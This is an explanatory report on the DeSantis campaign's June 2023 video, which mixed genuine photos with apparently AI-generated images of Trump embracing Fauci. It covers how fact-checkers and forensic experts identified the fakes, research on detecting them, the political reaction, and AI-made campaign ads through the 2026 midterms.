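# The DeSantis campaign's AI-generated images of Trump embracing Fauci, June 2023

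## What did the DeSantis campaign post, and what was new about it?

On 5 June 2023 the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, posted a video on Twitter attacking Donald Trump, his rival for the party's nomination, for not firing Anthony Fauci during the Covid-19 pandemic. The video included six still pictures of Trump and Fauci together. Three are real photographs, and the other three, which show Trump hugging or kissing Fauci, are fakes. Forensic experts judged that the fakes were made with generative AI, software that produces images and other media from a user's instructions. The campaign never said whether it had used such software.

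DeSantis had entered the race less than two weeks earlier, on 24 May, in a live audio conversation with Elon Musk, then Twitter's chief executive. The stream crashed repeatedly (Peoples, Gomez Licon and Izaguirre, 2023, *DeSantis' presidential campaign announcement plagued by glitches on Twitter*). DeSantis started well behind Trump. A May survey for Reuters put Trump at 49% among Republicans and DeSantis at 19%, down from 30% in March (Ipsos, 2023). In the next poll, on 9–12 June, the week after the video, Trump had 43% and DeSantis 22% (Ipsos, 2023). The June sample included only 337 Republicans, so the shift is too small to show a real change in support.

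Fauci had directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for decades and became the public face of the federal response to the pandemic, first under Trump and then as President Joe Biden's chief medical adviser. He retired in 2022. According to the Bangor Daily News, many Republicans believed his advice had kept businesses and schools closed unnecessarily. *Lack of Preparedness Among Top Reactions Americans Have* (Funk and Tyson, 2022) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,588 US adults from September 2022. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 57% called Fauci's effect on the country's handling of the outbreak mostly negative and 11% called it mostly positive. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 5% called it mostly negative and 62% mostly positive.

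Closeness to Fauci was therefore a liability in a Republican primary. Dupré observed in *Ron DeSantis Ad Features AI-Generated Images of Donald Trump Kissing Fauci* that DeSantis, who owed part of his national standing to Florida's loose Covid rules, had made Trump's closeness to Fauci central to his bid. He accused Trump of "turning the country over" to Fauci in March 2020. DeSantis had himself praised Fauci that year for "really doing a good job", according to CNN reporting cited by Morris (2023) in *DeSantis campaign reportedly uses A.I.-generated images to attack Trump*.

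### The video

The post came from DeSantis War Room, the Twitter account that the campaign's rapid response team used to attack rivals and answer attacks. Christina Pushaw, a DeSantis aide, started the account in August 2022, according to Malashenko (2023) in *Fact Check*. The caption said Trump "became a household name by FIRING countless people" on television and ended with "But when it came to Fauci..."

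The video runs for 44 seconds, according to AFP's *Ron DeSantis ad uses AI-generated photos of Trump, Fauci* (2023). It opens with old clips from *The Apprentice*, the television show on which Trump dismissed contestants with the words "You're fired!" On-screen text labels him "Reality TV Trump". The video then cuts to footage from Trump's presidency, labeled "Real Life Trump", in which he praises Fauci and explains why he will not fire him.

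Those recordings are genuine. Twitter users said so in a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate, which appeared beneath the tweet. CNN's reporters quoted the note in WPTV's *DeSantis campaign posts fake images of Trump hugging Fauci*. Sportskeeda's *Fact check* includes a transcript of the clips, though its writer mistook the whole video for a fabrication. In the clips, Trump calls Fauci "a wonderful guy", predicts "a firestorm on the left" if he fires him, and says there is always a bomb when Fauci goes on television, but "there's a bigger bomb if you fire him".

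About 25 seconds in, as Trump talks about the bomb, six pictures fill the screen in two rows of three. The layout below follows VERIFY's *No, these photographs of Trump hugging Fauci are not real*, which isolated each picture and looked for its origin.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | Fake. Trump and Fauci embrace in what looks like the White House briefing room. | Genuine. Trump listens while Fauci briefs the press. Alex Wong, distributed by Getty Images, 20 March 2020. | Genuine. Trump visits the National Institutes of Health. Chia-Chi Chang, staff photographer there, 3 March 2020. |
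| **Bottom row** | Genuine. Fauci, Trump and Vice President Mike Pence at a coronavirus briefing. Jonathan Ernst, distributed by Reuters, 25 March 2020. | Fake. Trump kisses Fauci beside a flag and a pillar. | Fake. The two men hug. |

Reuters' *With apparently fake photos, DeSantis raises AI ante* noted that nothing in the video disclosed any use of AI. The video did show the words "REAL LIFE TRUMP" in bold yellow capitals, according to Semafor's *DeSantis campaign shares fake Trump/Fauci images, prompting new AI fears* (2023). The phrase was part of the video's running contrast with reality television, and whoever wrote it may not have meant that every picture was authentic, but it appeared over images of three events that never took place.

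The real material in the video was enough to criticize Trump for keeping Fauci on, and it included Trump giving his reasons in his own voice. The fake images added affection that was absent from the record, and mixing them with real material made that affection easier to believe. "It was particularly sneaky to intermix the real and the fake images," Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023). The fakes were also easier to believe because, as Aaron Blake pointed out in the Washington Post's *DeSantis ushers in our fake-images-in-politics nightmare* (2023), most people would see them very small and only briefly in a social media feed.

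Morris reported that the video had more than 8.3 million views by 9 June. That count includes views from after the press coverage and the Community Note of 8 June, so it doesn't measure how many people the pictures fooled.

### What the tools could do by mid-2023

The three pictures are deepfakes if the experts are right about how they were made. Deepfakes are realistic media, made or altered with AI, that show a real person saying or doing something that did not happen. Researchers distinguish them from "cheapfakes", which are cruder and made with ordinary editing. In *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, the political scientists Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023) collect both in one database. This is sensible, since hand-edited pictures can mislead people too. Making hyper-realistic fakes had once taken more skill, but by 2023, they wrote, people could do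 it with minimal expertise.

An image generator produces a picture from a typed description, called a prompt. The best-known products in June 2023 included DALL-E and Stability AI's image generators. Image generators had become much more accessible only over the previous year, according to Press Herald's *Republicans counter Biden announcement with dystopian AI-aided video* (2023). Reuters described the new tools as making convincing deepfakes "cheap and easy", and the Bangor Daily News reported that free or cheap apps could clone a voice from a short recording.

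Later evidence is consistent with this. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024 and found that most involved easily accessible tools and little technical skill. Because it relied on press reports, it may have missed covert or sophisticated operations, but the covert cases hardly matter for a campaign's rapid response team. A one-sentence prompt could now produce a scene that would once have required a competent retoucher.

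### Was it a first?

Semafor's reporters thought the video might be "a long-predicted landmark", by which they meant a widely distributed, digitally generated image that a presidential campaign had produced as part of an attack on an opponent and clearly intended to look real to a casual viewer. Will Adler, an election technologist at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, told them that it stood out to him as new because people could "reasonably think these are real pictures that actually illustrate something that happened". It was early in the campaign season, but there were already several other cases against which to test that judgement.

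The most prominent example was a 30-second advertisement that the Republican National Committee released on 25 April 2023, the day Biden announced his bid for re-election. It imagined his second term: China invades Taiwan, crowds of migrants cross a river, and troops stand outside San Francisco, which is closed because of crime and fentanyl. It was the first national campaign advertisement made up entirely of AI images, according to the Council on Foreign Relations essay *Artificial Intelligence Enters Political Arena*. Small white text in the upper left corner read "Built entirely with AI imagery". Even without the label, viewers were unlikely to mistake the scenes for news footage, because the advertisement was set in the future.

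Trump and his family had also shared AI material targeting DeSantis. In May, Trump shared a two-minute parody of DeSantis's failed campaign launch on Twitter, with imitation voices for DeSantis, Musk, the financier George Soros, former vice president Dick Cheney, Adolf Hitler and Satan. His son Donald Trump Jr. shared a scene from the sitcom *The Office* in which DeSantis's face and voice replaced those of Steve Carell's character, who has unknowingly put on a woman's suit. Neither clip carried an AI disclaimer. The Bangor Daily News reported that other users seemed to have made both clips and apparently meant viewers to notice the doctoring. The *Office* clip is more technically impressive, but realism alone does not determine whether a clip deceives viewers, since even a perfect face swap into a famous comedy need not convince anyone that DeSantis had appeared in it.

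A video from late May showed fighter jets flying over DeSantis after a speech. Someone had added the jets, but it is unclear whether they used AI or did it by hand. Semafor attributed the video to the campaign, while AFP and CNN both attributed it to Never Back Down, a super PAC (an outside group that may raise and spend unlimited sums in support of a candidate). Of all the 2023 material, this video comes closest to the Fauci pictures, since a viewer could well have believed the jets were real. But the jets were added to footage of a real event, and they flattered DeSantis without harming anyone's reputation.

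Two cases from 2020 are stronger evidence against the claim. During that year's campaign, Trump retweeted an altered clip of Biden playing a song from his phone at a rally. Biden had played "Despacito", but the clip replaced it with N.W.A.'s anti-police anthem, as CNN recalled in WPTV's report. A presidential candidate had spread a believable falsehood about his opponent without using AI. Trump's campaign had also already misled voters about Trump and Fauci. In October 2020 it aired an advertisement that used Fauci's words out of context to suggest an endorsement, which Fauci denied, as Malashenko noted.

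The claim therefore holds only with its qualifications. Deceptive editing had a history, a national party had already used AI imagery in its advertising, and realistic face-swaps were in circulation. The combination was new: a major presidential campaign used its own account to publish invented scenes that could pass for photographs, and presented them as evidence against a rival. "Published" is safer than Semafor's "produced" because AFP could not determine where the pictures came from, and a supporter outside the campaign may have made them.

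The journalists who called it a first mostly hedged. Blake wrote that it "appears to be" the first such use by a major presidential campaign, and Malashenko called it only one of the first examples of AI images entering US election campaigns without a proper disclaimer. Adler's point about belief is a judgement about what viewers could reasonably think, and nobody had tested what they did think. VERIFY reported that some Twitter users quickly called the pictures fake, and CNN's reporters found the two men somewhat cartoonish. But Blake observed that few people noticed anything until 8 June, three days after the post. People who stop and enlarge a picture are a poor guide to how others see it while scrolling, and on balance Adler's reading seems right.

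### How researchers have filed the case

The episode has since become a standard example of misuse in the research literature. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists it as *Incident 547* and describes it as "possibly the first time a major U.S. presidential campaign deployed deepfakes" to mislead the electorate. The entry names DeSantis's campaign as the alleged deployer of the AI system, Trump and Fauci as the harmed parties, and the developer as unknown. Under a risk taxonomy from MIT, the case is labelled intentional and classified as "Malicious Actors & Misuse", in the subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Because a program assigned those MIT labels and the entry relies on two press reports, AFP's and Blake's, it adds no independent evidence about what the campaign knew or meant.

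Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and two other Google organisations, classify the case differently. The most common goal in their collection, at 27% of reported cases, was to shape public opinion, and among the strategies for doing so they distinguish disinformation from defamation. Disinformation includes synthetic scenes of urban decay and faked "leaked" recordings of politicians. Defamation means showing political figures in compromising situations that damage their standing, and they cite AFP's article as an example of AI images that place politicians "in intimate settings with other public figures". They therefore treat the harm as mainly to Trump's reputation, while the MIT category emphasises the harm to the public that saw the video.

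## How did AFP and others establish that the images were fake?

AFP was the first to identify the fakes, according to the US public radio network NPR. AFP's screenshots of the video date from 6 June, the day after the post. Neither campaign answered AFP's questions, and nobody produced an original file, so its reporters and the three forensic experts they consulted had only the small pictures shown together in a compressed video on Twitter. VERIFY, Reuters and Malashenko, who writes for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, examined the same pictures. Between them, they searched for earlier copies, looked for visible flaws, compared the scene with the real room and ran forensic detectors.

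### Searching for earlier copies

A reverse image search looks online for earlier copies of a picture. VERIFY ran one on each of the six pictures and traced three of them to the news and government photographers who took them in March 2020. It found no copies of the other three from before the video, and AFP's searches for them also found nothing.

These matches were convincing because they led to a named photographer, a date, a public event and an organisation that vouches for the picture. A match alone doesn't prove that a picture is genuine, since a fake can circulate for years before someone reuses it.

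Farid told AFP that the empty searches made it "highly likely" that the pictures were fabricated. An empty search is usually weak evidence, because most people's photographs never reach the open web and search engines miss some that do. But VERIFY argued that journalists surrounded Trump at public events, especially when he appeared with Fauci during the pandemic, so somebody would have photographed any such hug and many outlets would have published it. For the pictures to be real, all three embraces would have had to go unreported until they appeared together in a rival's attack video.

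An empty search does not prove that the images were fake. A White House aide could have taken a photograph and kept it private, and a search can miss a copy that somebody has cropped or altered. An empty search also does not show whether an image was made with AI or edited by hand, although hand editing usually starts from existing photographs, which a search might find.

### Flaws in the pictures

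Matthew Stamm, an engineer at Drexel University who specialises in detecting falsified images, pointed AFP to Trump's hair. In all three fakes its texture is inconsistent, and it is much blurrier than his ears or the rest of his face. Video compression also blurs pictures, but it would not normally blur the hair and leave the ear beside it sharp. Malashenko likened the hair to cotton candy and compared it with Trump's official portrait, where the strands are visible.

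The most obvious mistake is in the top-left picture, where a sign behind the two men resembles the one in the White House briefing room but has nonsense lettering, which VERIFY read as "MEHTHAP". Malashenko added that the real sign is oval and light blue, while the one in the picture is rectangular and dark. Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, noticed that Trump's right arm reaches too far around Fauci.

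In the bottom-centre picture, where Trump kisses Fauci, the experts found irregular patterns between the stars on the flag. Lyu said the thumb on Trump's right hand is in an unnatural position. Stamm noted that the left hand seems to have no thumb and blends into the right. AFP's reporters saw that the ridges on the pillar differ in size. For the bottom-right picture, Farid compared Trump's ear with stock photographs and found that they differed in shape.

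The sign is much stronger evidence of fakery than the ear or the men's heights, since no camera angle would make "The White House" read "MEHTHAP". An ear can look different when the head is at another angle. Malashenko's observation that the two men look almost equally tall, though Fauci is much shorter, is suggestive, but people bend when they hug. The sign also suggests that the image was made with AI, because image generators of the time often garbled text, while a retoucher who pasted two men in front of a photograph of the room would have had no reason to change the sign.

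Looking for flaws can mislead, because people who expect a fake also find flaws in real photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked laypeople to judge photographs of the kind that parties submit in consumer disputes. Participants called 51% of the genuine receipts synthetic, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. Specific errors that several experts agree on are better evidence than one viewer's unease, but they still need support from outside the picture.

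### The real briefing room

AFP found some of the evidence in its own archive. In the kissing picture, the flag and the pillar block the White House emblem. A photograph that Mandel Ngan took for AFP on 13 April 2020 shows the actual room, with the flag on one side of the fully visible emblem and the pillar on the other.

This check tests the picture against a fact about a real place, so it works however well the generator draws hands or hair, and anyone can repeat it with other photographs of the room. AFP also used a photograph from the right period, whereas Malashenko compared the sign with a 2023 broadcast, by which time somebody could in principle have replaced it. Somebody could have moved a flag, and a photographer standing far to one side could make an object overlap the emblem, but it is hard to see how a change of position would bring a fixed pillar and a flag together from opposite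 sides. The mismatch is therefore good evidence that the scene never happened in that room, but it does not show how somebody made the picture.

### Traces that the eye cannot see

The most direct evidence that AI made the images came from Stamm's forensic detector, a program that looks for statistical traces left by image generators. Stamm told Reuters that it consistently classified the three images as fake. The results also suggested that the images came from a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind DALL-E and Stability AI's products. Malashenko ran the images through a commercial detector, Hive Moderation, which rated all three as extremely likely to be AI-generated.

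A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the instruction appears. A camera records light on a sensor and usually compresses the result. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) showed how to expose the difference. They used a filter f to estimate the scene in an image X without its fine noise, then subtracted that estimate to get a residual, R = X − f(X). They treated the residual as the generator's fixed "fingerprint" plus random noise. The fingerprint is faint in any one picture, so they averaged the residuals of 1,000 images from the same generator to cancel most of the noise. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into repeating patterns, then showed the fingerprint as peaks, which were strong for Stable Diffusion and weak for DALL-E 2.

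A detector has to judge a single picture, so developers usually train a neural network on many images labelled as real or generated until it learns to pick up such traces. Different generator designs leave different traces, so a detector can suggest which family of models made an image as well as whether it is fake. Stamm had worked on related problems for years. *Exposing Fake Images with Forensic Similarity Graphs* (2019), which he co-wrote, compares small patches of an image to see whether they share the traces of one camera and one processing history.

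Detectors are weakest on images like those in the DeSantis video. Social networks shrink and compress pictures, which can erase the traces that detectors look for. Corvi and colleagues measured this effect using AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real picture. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. They trained their best detector on images from an older type of generator. Its AUC on DALL-E 2 images fell from 95% to 64% when they resized and compressed the images. On Stable Diffusion images, its AUC stayed at about 94%, but it labelled pictures correctly as real or fake only 58% of the time, because the cut-off score that worked in training did not suit the new images.

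Reuters did not report the error rate of Stamm's tool, so it is hard to say how reliable its verdict is on its own. But published detectors often miss fakes and seldom label real photographs as fake; the three that Tan and colleagues tested correctly classified at least 97.5% of real photographs. If Stamm's tool behaved similarly, its "fake" verdict was stronger evidence than a "real" one would have been.

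### How sure the experts were

Farid concluded that the three images were "almost certainly AI generated". Lyu was "pretty sure these are not real photos", which doesn't specify AI. The evidence that the embraces never took place is stronger than the evidence about the technique, because the searches that found nothing, the garbled sign and the misplaced pillar all count against authenticity, whatever tool somebody used. The evidence for AI in particular is the type of flaws and the results from the two detectors. Together they make hand editing a poor explanation, though they don't rule out some retouching afterwards.

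Nobody has publicly identified who made the pictures or which product they used, and "a diffusion model" describes most of the popular image generators of 2023.

### Would the same checks work now?

In June 2023, Berkeley professor Farid told NPR that the visible problems would "eventually get resolved". His Berkeley colleague James O'Brien, a computer scientist, told Reuters the same month that AI images would at some point no longer differ from real ones at all, and then "there will be nothing to detect".

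Farid's prediction has largely come true for the best generators. Tan and colleagues collected 200 real photographs of things such as damaged cars and spoiled food, had an AI model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six recent image generators, which produced 1,200 fakes. They showed 136 laypeople 20 images each, half of them real. The participants knew some were AI-generated and could answer "unsure", but they could not zoom in. They were right 64.8% of the time, not counting "unsure" answers. They caught 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, no better than guessing. Looking for longer didn't seem to help. The slowest fifth of answers were 60.6% correct and the fastest fifth 72%, probably because people spent longer on the hard cases.

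Other experiments found quite different accuracy rates. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that 1,664 people averaged 85.2% on portraits from two generators available in July 2025. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that untrained people did better on faces made through GPT-5 (75–82%) than on faces from StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator (57–58%). Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reported 54% among 165 users.

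Much of the spread in results comes from the choice of pictures. Pavão deliberately picked difficult ones, while Kim and Kim used portraits, in which many participants noticed an odd texture or a painted look. A campaign that wants to deceive can generate dozens of versions and publish the most convincing, so the results for difficult images are probably the better guide to how well people spot a political fake.

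The flaws that gave the Fauci pictures away are also becoming less useful for spotting fakes. In a sample of 100 GPT-5 faces, Guo and colleagues found no unreal backgrounds, no misshapen clothing and no ears merging into hair. Between a fifth and half of the images still had overly smooth hair, and most had an idealised look that viewers can easily sense but would struggle to cite as evidence. Training can still help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson in spotting flaws, and their accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%. But Guo and colleagues found that a general lesson left accuracy on single GPT-5 faces almost unchanged, while a lesson on the typical features of that model's images raised it from 82% to 94%. Fact-checkers often can't apply such a specific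 lesson because they don't know which model made a picture.

Detectors have a similar problem with images from generators they were not trained on. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors, as released, on 253,200 images, half of them from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. Most scored close to 50%. The team's own detector, trained on a small share of the new images, reached 88.5%, but it fell to about 70% on two outside collections. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, an average AUC of 93.4% on 14 generators released after December 2024. O'Brien's prediction has therefore not come true so far. Recent images still contain traces, and a detector with suitable training can find many of them.

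The most relevant test of detectors for pictures from political feeds is *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used 232 real and fake images from the database of political deepfakes that Walker and Schiff helped to build. Most of the images came from X (formerly Twitter), and most were low resolution. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of only 74.8%, although paid tools generally did better. General-purpose AI models can't easily replace these detectors. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with existing labels on 78.3% of 340 images, and that most of its errors were missed fakes.

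Of the four methods, looking for flaws by eye has lost the most reliability. An outdated detector may do even worse than a person, as the near-chance results show, but its developers can retrain it. A nonsense sign still exposes a fake, but a lack of visible flaws now doesn't show that a picture is real. Comparing the image with a real place has remained more reliable, because a generator can draw a convincing room and still get the layout wrong. This comparison will fail when someone uses AI to alter only the people in a genuine photograph of the room.

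Tracing a picture's origin has remained the most useful method because it doesn't depend on how good the fake looks. Fact-checkers also have new tools for it. Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in images from its AI products, and OpenAI adopted it in 2026, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* describes a reverse image search that returned the label "Made with Google AI" for a fake scene in Birmingham. The watermark cannot show whether AI made the whole picture or only changed part of it, and its absence doesn't prove that a picture is real. Tan and colleagues point out that people can run open generators without any watermark, or remove one by having a second model lightly repaint the image.

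Older reporting methods still work. In a later case, AFP tracked down the creator of a fake and established that it was made with Google's AI. But for the Fauci pictures, the strongest clue was the lack of any earlier copy, which is useful evidence only for people whom photographers follow everywhere. It would have been far weaker if the fakes had shown Trump and Fauci embracing in a private room.

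## Who condemned the images, how did the DeSantis side answer, and did the objection last?

Most of the public criticism of the video came on Thursday 8 June 2023, three days after the post, and the politicians who spoke up supported Trump. J.D. Vance, an Ohio senator who had endorsed him, wrote on Twitter that "smearing Donald Trump with fake AI images is completely unacceptable". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, shared Vance's message and added that "those fake AI campaign ads" should come down immediately.

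The Community Note appeared that afternoon. CNN's report, which WPTV carried, quoted its statement that "3 still shots showing Trump embracing Fauci are AI-generated images" and that the rest was authentic. Morris quoted a different version, in which the complaint was that the video mixed real and AI-generated pictures "without noting they are fake". Twitter users can write competing notes on the same post, so both may have appeared at different times. Both versions stated the use of AI as fact, although the forensic experts had only inferred it.

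The Trump campaign first responded with a taunt from an adviser, who called the pictures "fake images from a fake campaign for a fake candidate" (Elkind and Murray, 2023, *Trump, DeSantis camps trade blows over AI-generated images of ex-president hugging Fauci*). The adviser also compared the stunt to Jeb Bush, who had once asked a silent campaign audience to "please clap". On Thursday evening, Trump's team made a more serious accusation on Twitter, saying the DeSantis camp was feigning confusion between memes and the video's "deceitful fake images", Reuters reported.

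The distinction Trump's team drew is sensible. A meme, in this sense, is a joke picture that nobody is supposed to believe, and the Fauci pictures were harmful because people might believe them. Reuters agreed that Trump seemed to have shared mainly obvious fakes. But Trump had not always met his team's standard. He had also posted an AI-generated picture of himself praying, as NPR noted, and had shared a believable doctored clip of Biden's 2020 rally.

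### Was the condemnation bipartisan?

The June 2023 reports by Reuters, CNN, NPR, Fox News and Semafor quote no Democratic officeholder on the video, so they don't support the claim people sometimes make that the reaction was bipartisan. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, did introduce a bill to require an AI disclaimer, but the Bangor Daily News dates it to 5 June, the day the video appeared and before anyone had publicly identified the fakes. Democrats later used the case to argue for regulation.

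The clearest criticism from outside the Republican Party came from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The following Tuesday, it asked DeSantis to take the video down and pledge not to use deepfakes to trick voters, Common Dreams reported. The group argued that all parties have an equal interest in preventing abuse of the technology because anyone can use it to deceive. The American Association of Political Consultants had called deepfakes a "dangerous threat to democracy" in May, before the video came out.

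It is also unclear whether Republican critics such as Vance objected to fake images in general or only to their use against Trump. Vance's post condemned smearing Trump in particular, and his office did not respond when Fox News asked whether campaigns should be able to use AI-generated or photoshopped pictures at all.

### How DeSantis's side defended the video

In the published responses, nobody on DeSantis's side said the pictures were real. Semafor noted that the campaign had not denied they were fake, but the campaign did not answer when asked whether AI or some other method had produced them. Reuters, Morris and VERIFY got no answer from the campaign either. The defences came from an unnamed person close to the operation, Pushaw's Twitter account and a spokesman for Never Back Down, the super PAC supporting DeSantis.

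"This was not an ad, it was a social media post," the unnamed person told Semafor. Whether a campaign pays to distribute a video can matter in law, but it doesn't affect what viewers believe after watching it. If anything, the defence shows how narrow the word "advertisement" is, since the video attacked an opponent, came from a campaign account and reached millions of people without paid airtime.

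The same person asked why Trump's team had been "continuously posting fake images and false talking points to smear the governor". As an example, Pushaw posted a screenshot of Trump's picture of DeSantis riding a rhinoceros, a pun on RINO ("Republican in name only"), and wrote: "I think this might be an AI-generated image. Who knows?" The Bangor Daily News dates her post to 8 June, while Dupré dates it a day earlier, to Wednesday.

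The complaint about hypocrisy is partly fair, given Trump's record, but the image of DeSantis riding a rhinoceros is a poor example because nobody could have mistaken it for real. Even a better example would have shown only that Trump's side had behaved badly too. Semafor's reporters also thought the Fauci images might make it harder for DeSantis's team to object if Trump later used believable fakes against him.

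Matt Wolking, the Never Back Down spokesman, defended the political claim behind the images. "It is 100 percent true that Donald Trump empowered and embraced Fauci," he told The Verge, in remarks that Dupré quoted, and he pointed out that Trump had given Fauci a presidential commendation. The genuine clips in the video lend some support to that claim. But even if Trump embraced Fauci as an adviser, that doesn't make a picture of a physical embrace true. Asked whether AI had made the images, Wolking said that The Verge would "have to ask the campaign".

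The War Room account also made light of the criticism, publishing another video with a tongue-in-cheek disclaimer shortly after the original post, according to VERIFY. The disclaimer shows that the people running the account knew of the complaint about AI. They did not thereby admit that the complaint was correct, since they could have mocked it either way.

### Does deceptive AI use cost a campaign anything?

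DeSantis lost the nomination, but too much else happened in the race to attribute his loss to three images. Experiments can better isolate the effect of such images. The most relevant evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025), which reports three studies of more than 7,600 Americans in 2024, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance.

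They first measured disapproval. In April 2024 they showed 1,199 people short descriptions of ways campaigns use AI. Of those who judged deepfakes for negative campaigning, 72% were worried and 68% saw a violation of norms. For harmless deepfakes, 57% saw a violation.

To test whether people punish a party for AI use they disapprove of, they recruited 4,451 people that June, in roughly equal groups of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some participants read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, others read about deceptive use by Republican candidates, and a control group read about neither. Partisans who read about their own side's deception were more likely to see a violation of norms but rated their party no lower than the control group did. Independents did not significantly change their ratings of either party. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check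 whether an effect is small enough to ignore, and found no substantial shift in any group.

The anger seems to have turned toward the technology instead. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about deceptive campaign uses supported an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of the control group. When a campaign deceives voters with AI, the technology's developers and other users may therefore suffer most of the political damage.

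These results only partly apply to the DeSantis case. The participants read short texts, and the researchers acknowledge that vivid pictures and weeks of news coverage could have a stronger effect. The participants also rated parties, whereas Republican primary voters choose between candidates of the same party. A Republican who disliked the Fauci pictures could abandon DeSantis without helping a Democrat, so the penalty in a primary may be larger than the experiment suggests.

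Later polling measured whether voters disapprove of such tactics, not whether they punish candidates for using them. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 95% of likely voters in an October 2026 AAPC Foundation poll said it is unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. People can condemn a tactic and still vote for the candidate who used it, as the 2024 results suggest, so this near-unanimity may not indicate a strong norm.

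### Did the objection become a norm?

The objection did not restrain DeSantis's own allies for long. In July 2023, about six weeks after the Fauci video, the pro-DeSantis super PAC Never Back Down released an advertisement in which an AI imitation of Trump's voice read one of his posts on Truth Social, his social network. Poynter (2023) observed that a viewer wouldn't know that Trump had never said the words aloud. The super PAC confirmed that it had "utilized technology to give voice to Donald Trump's words". Chris LaCivita, a senior Trump adviser, called the advertisement a "desperate attempt" to deceive the public.

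The imitation was less deceptive than the Fauci pictures in that Trump had written the words. But it was a paid advertisement, part of a seven-figure purchase of airtime in Iowa, so nobody could dismiss it as just a social media post. Unlike the campaign in June, Never Back Down also admitted to using AI.

Campaigns seem to have been more cautious for a while. According to PolitiFact, a November 2025 study found them wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public, but PolitiFact saw signs in 2026 that this was changing. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle. Its count for the 2026 midterms rose quickly, and a later total from the journalism institute Poynter appears in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads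 in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

| 2026 count | Advertisements | Spending | Republican share | Without AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 69% of ads |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | 73% of ads |
| November | Not given | $187 million | 90% of ads | Not given |

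The 2024 baseline is probably too low, since Never Back Down's voice imitation alone was part of a seven-figure ad purchase during the campaign for the 2024 nomination. The popular claim that spending grew more than 3,000-fold therefore deserves little weight. The rise within 2026 is better evidence, though part of it may come from researchers looking harder.

The 2026 totals have limits too. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for AI visuals themselves. They call the result an undercount because many uses leave no visible sign. Searching for disclaimers also makes labelled advertisements easier to find, so the true share without a label is probably higher than 73%. The total also includes innocuous uses, such as an AI-made handshake in place of stock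 footage, so it does not measure spending on deepfakes.

Republicans' larger budgets explain only a little of the party split in AI spending. Republicans accounted for about 58% of the $463 million spent on US Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Their share of AI spending is far higher, at 88%. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, thinks Republican voters are more likely to accept AI advertisements because leaders such as Trump have promoted the industry, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The split complicates Public Citizen's argument that all parties have an equal interest in restraint. If one party uses a tactic much more than the other and suffers no harm from it, it has less reason to give it up.

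An ad from the Texas Senate race shows how much further campaigns have taken AI fabrication since 2023. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, used AI to show his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) quotes the fabricated Talarico as saying that "in the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian". Talarico replied that he had tried to ban such deepfakes in the state legislature and that "they are lying about a candidate in this race".

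Like the Fauci video, Paxton's advertisement came from a candidate's own campaign and showed a real opponent in a scene that never happened. Its fabrication is more elaborate, with speech and movement instead of the DeSantis video's three small stills. It is also more absurd, so Trump's team could have called the crayon a meme under the distinction it drew in 2023, whereas the hugs looked like ordinary news photographs. But a viewer who misses the exaggeration will take a false quotation as real, and 95% of likely voters called that use of AI unacceptable.

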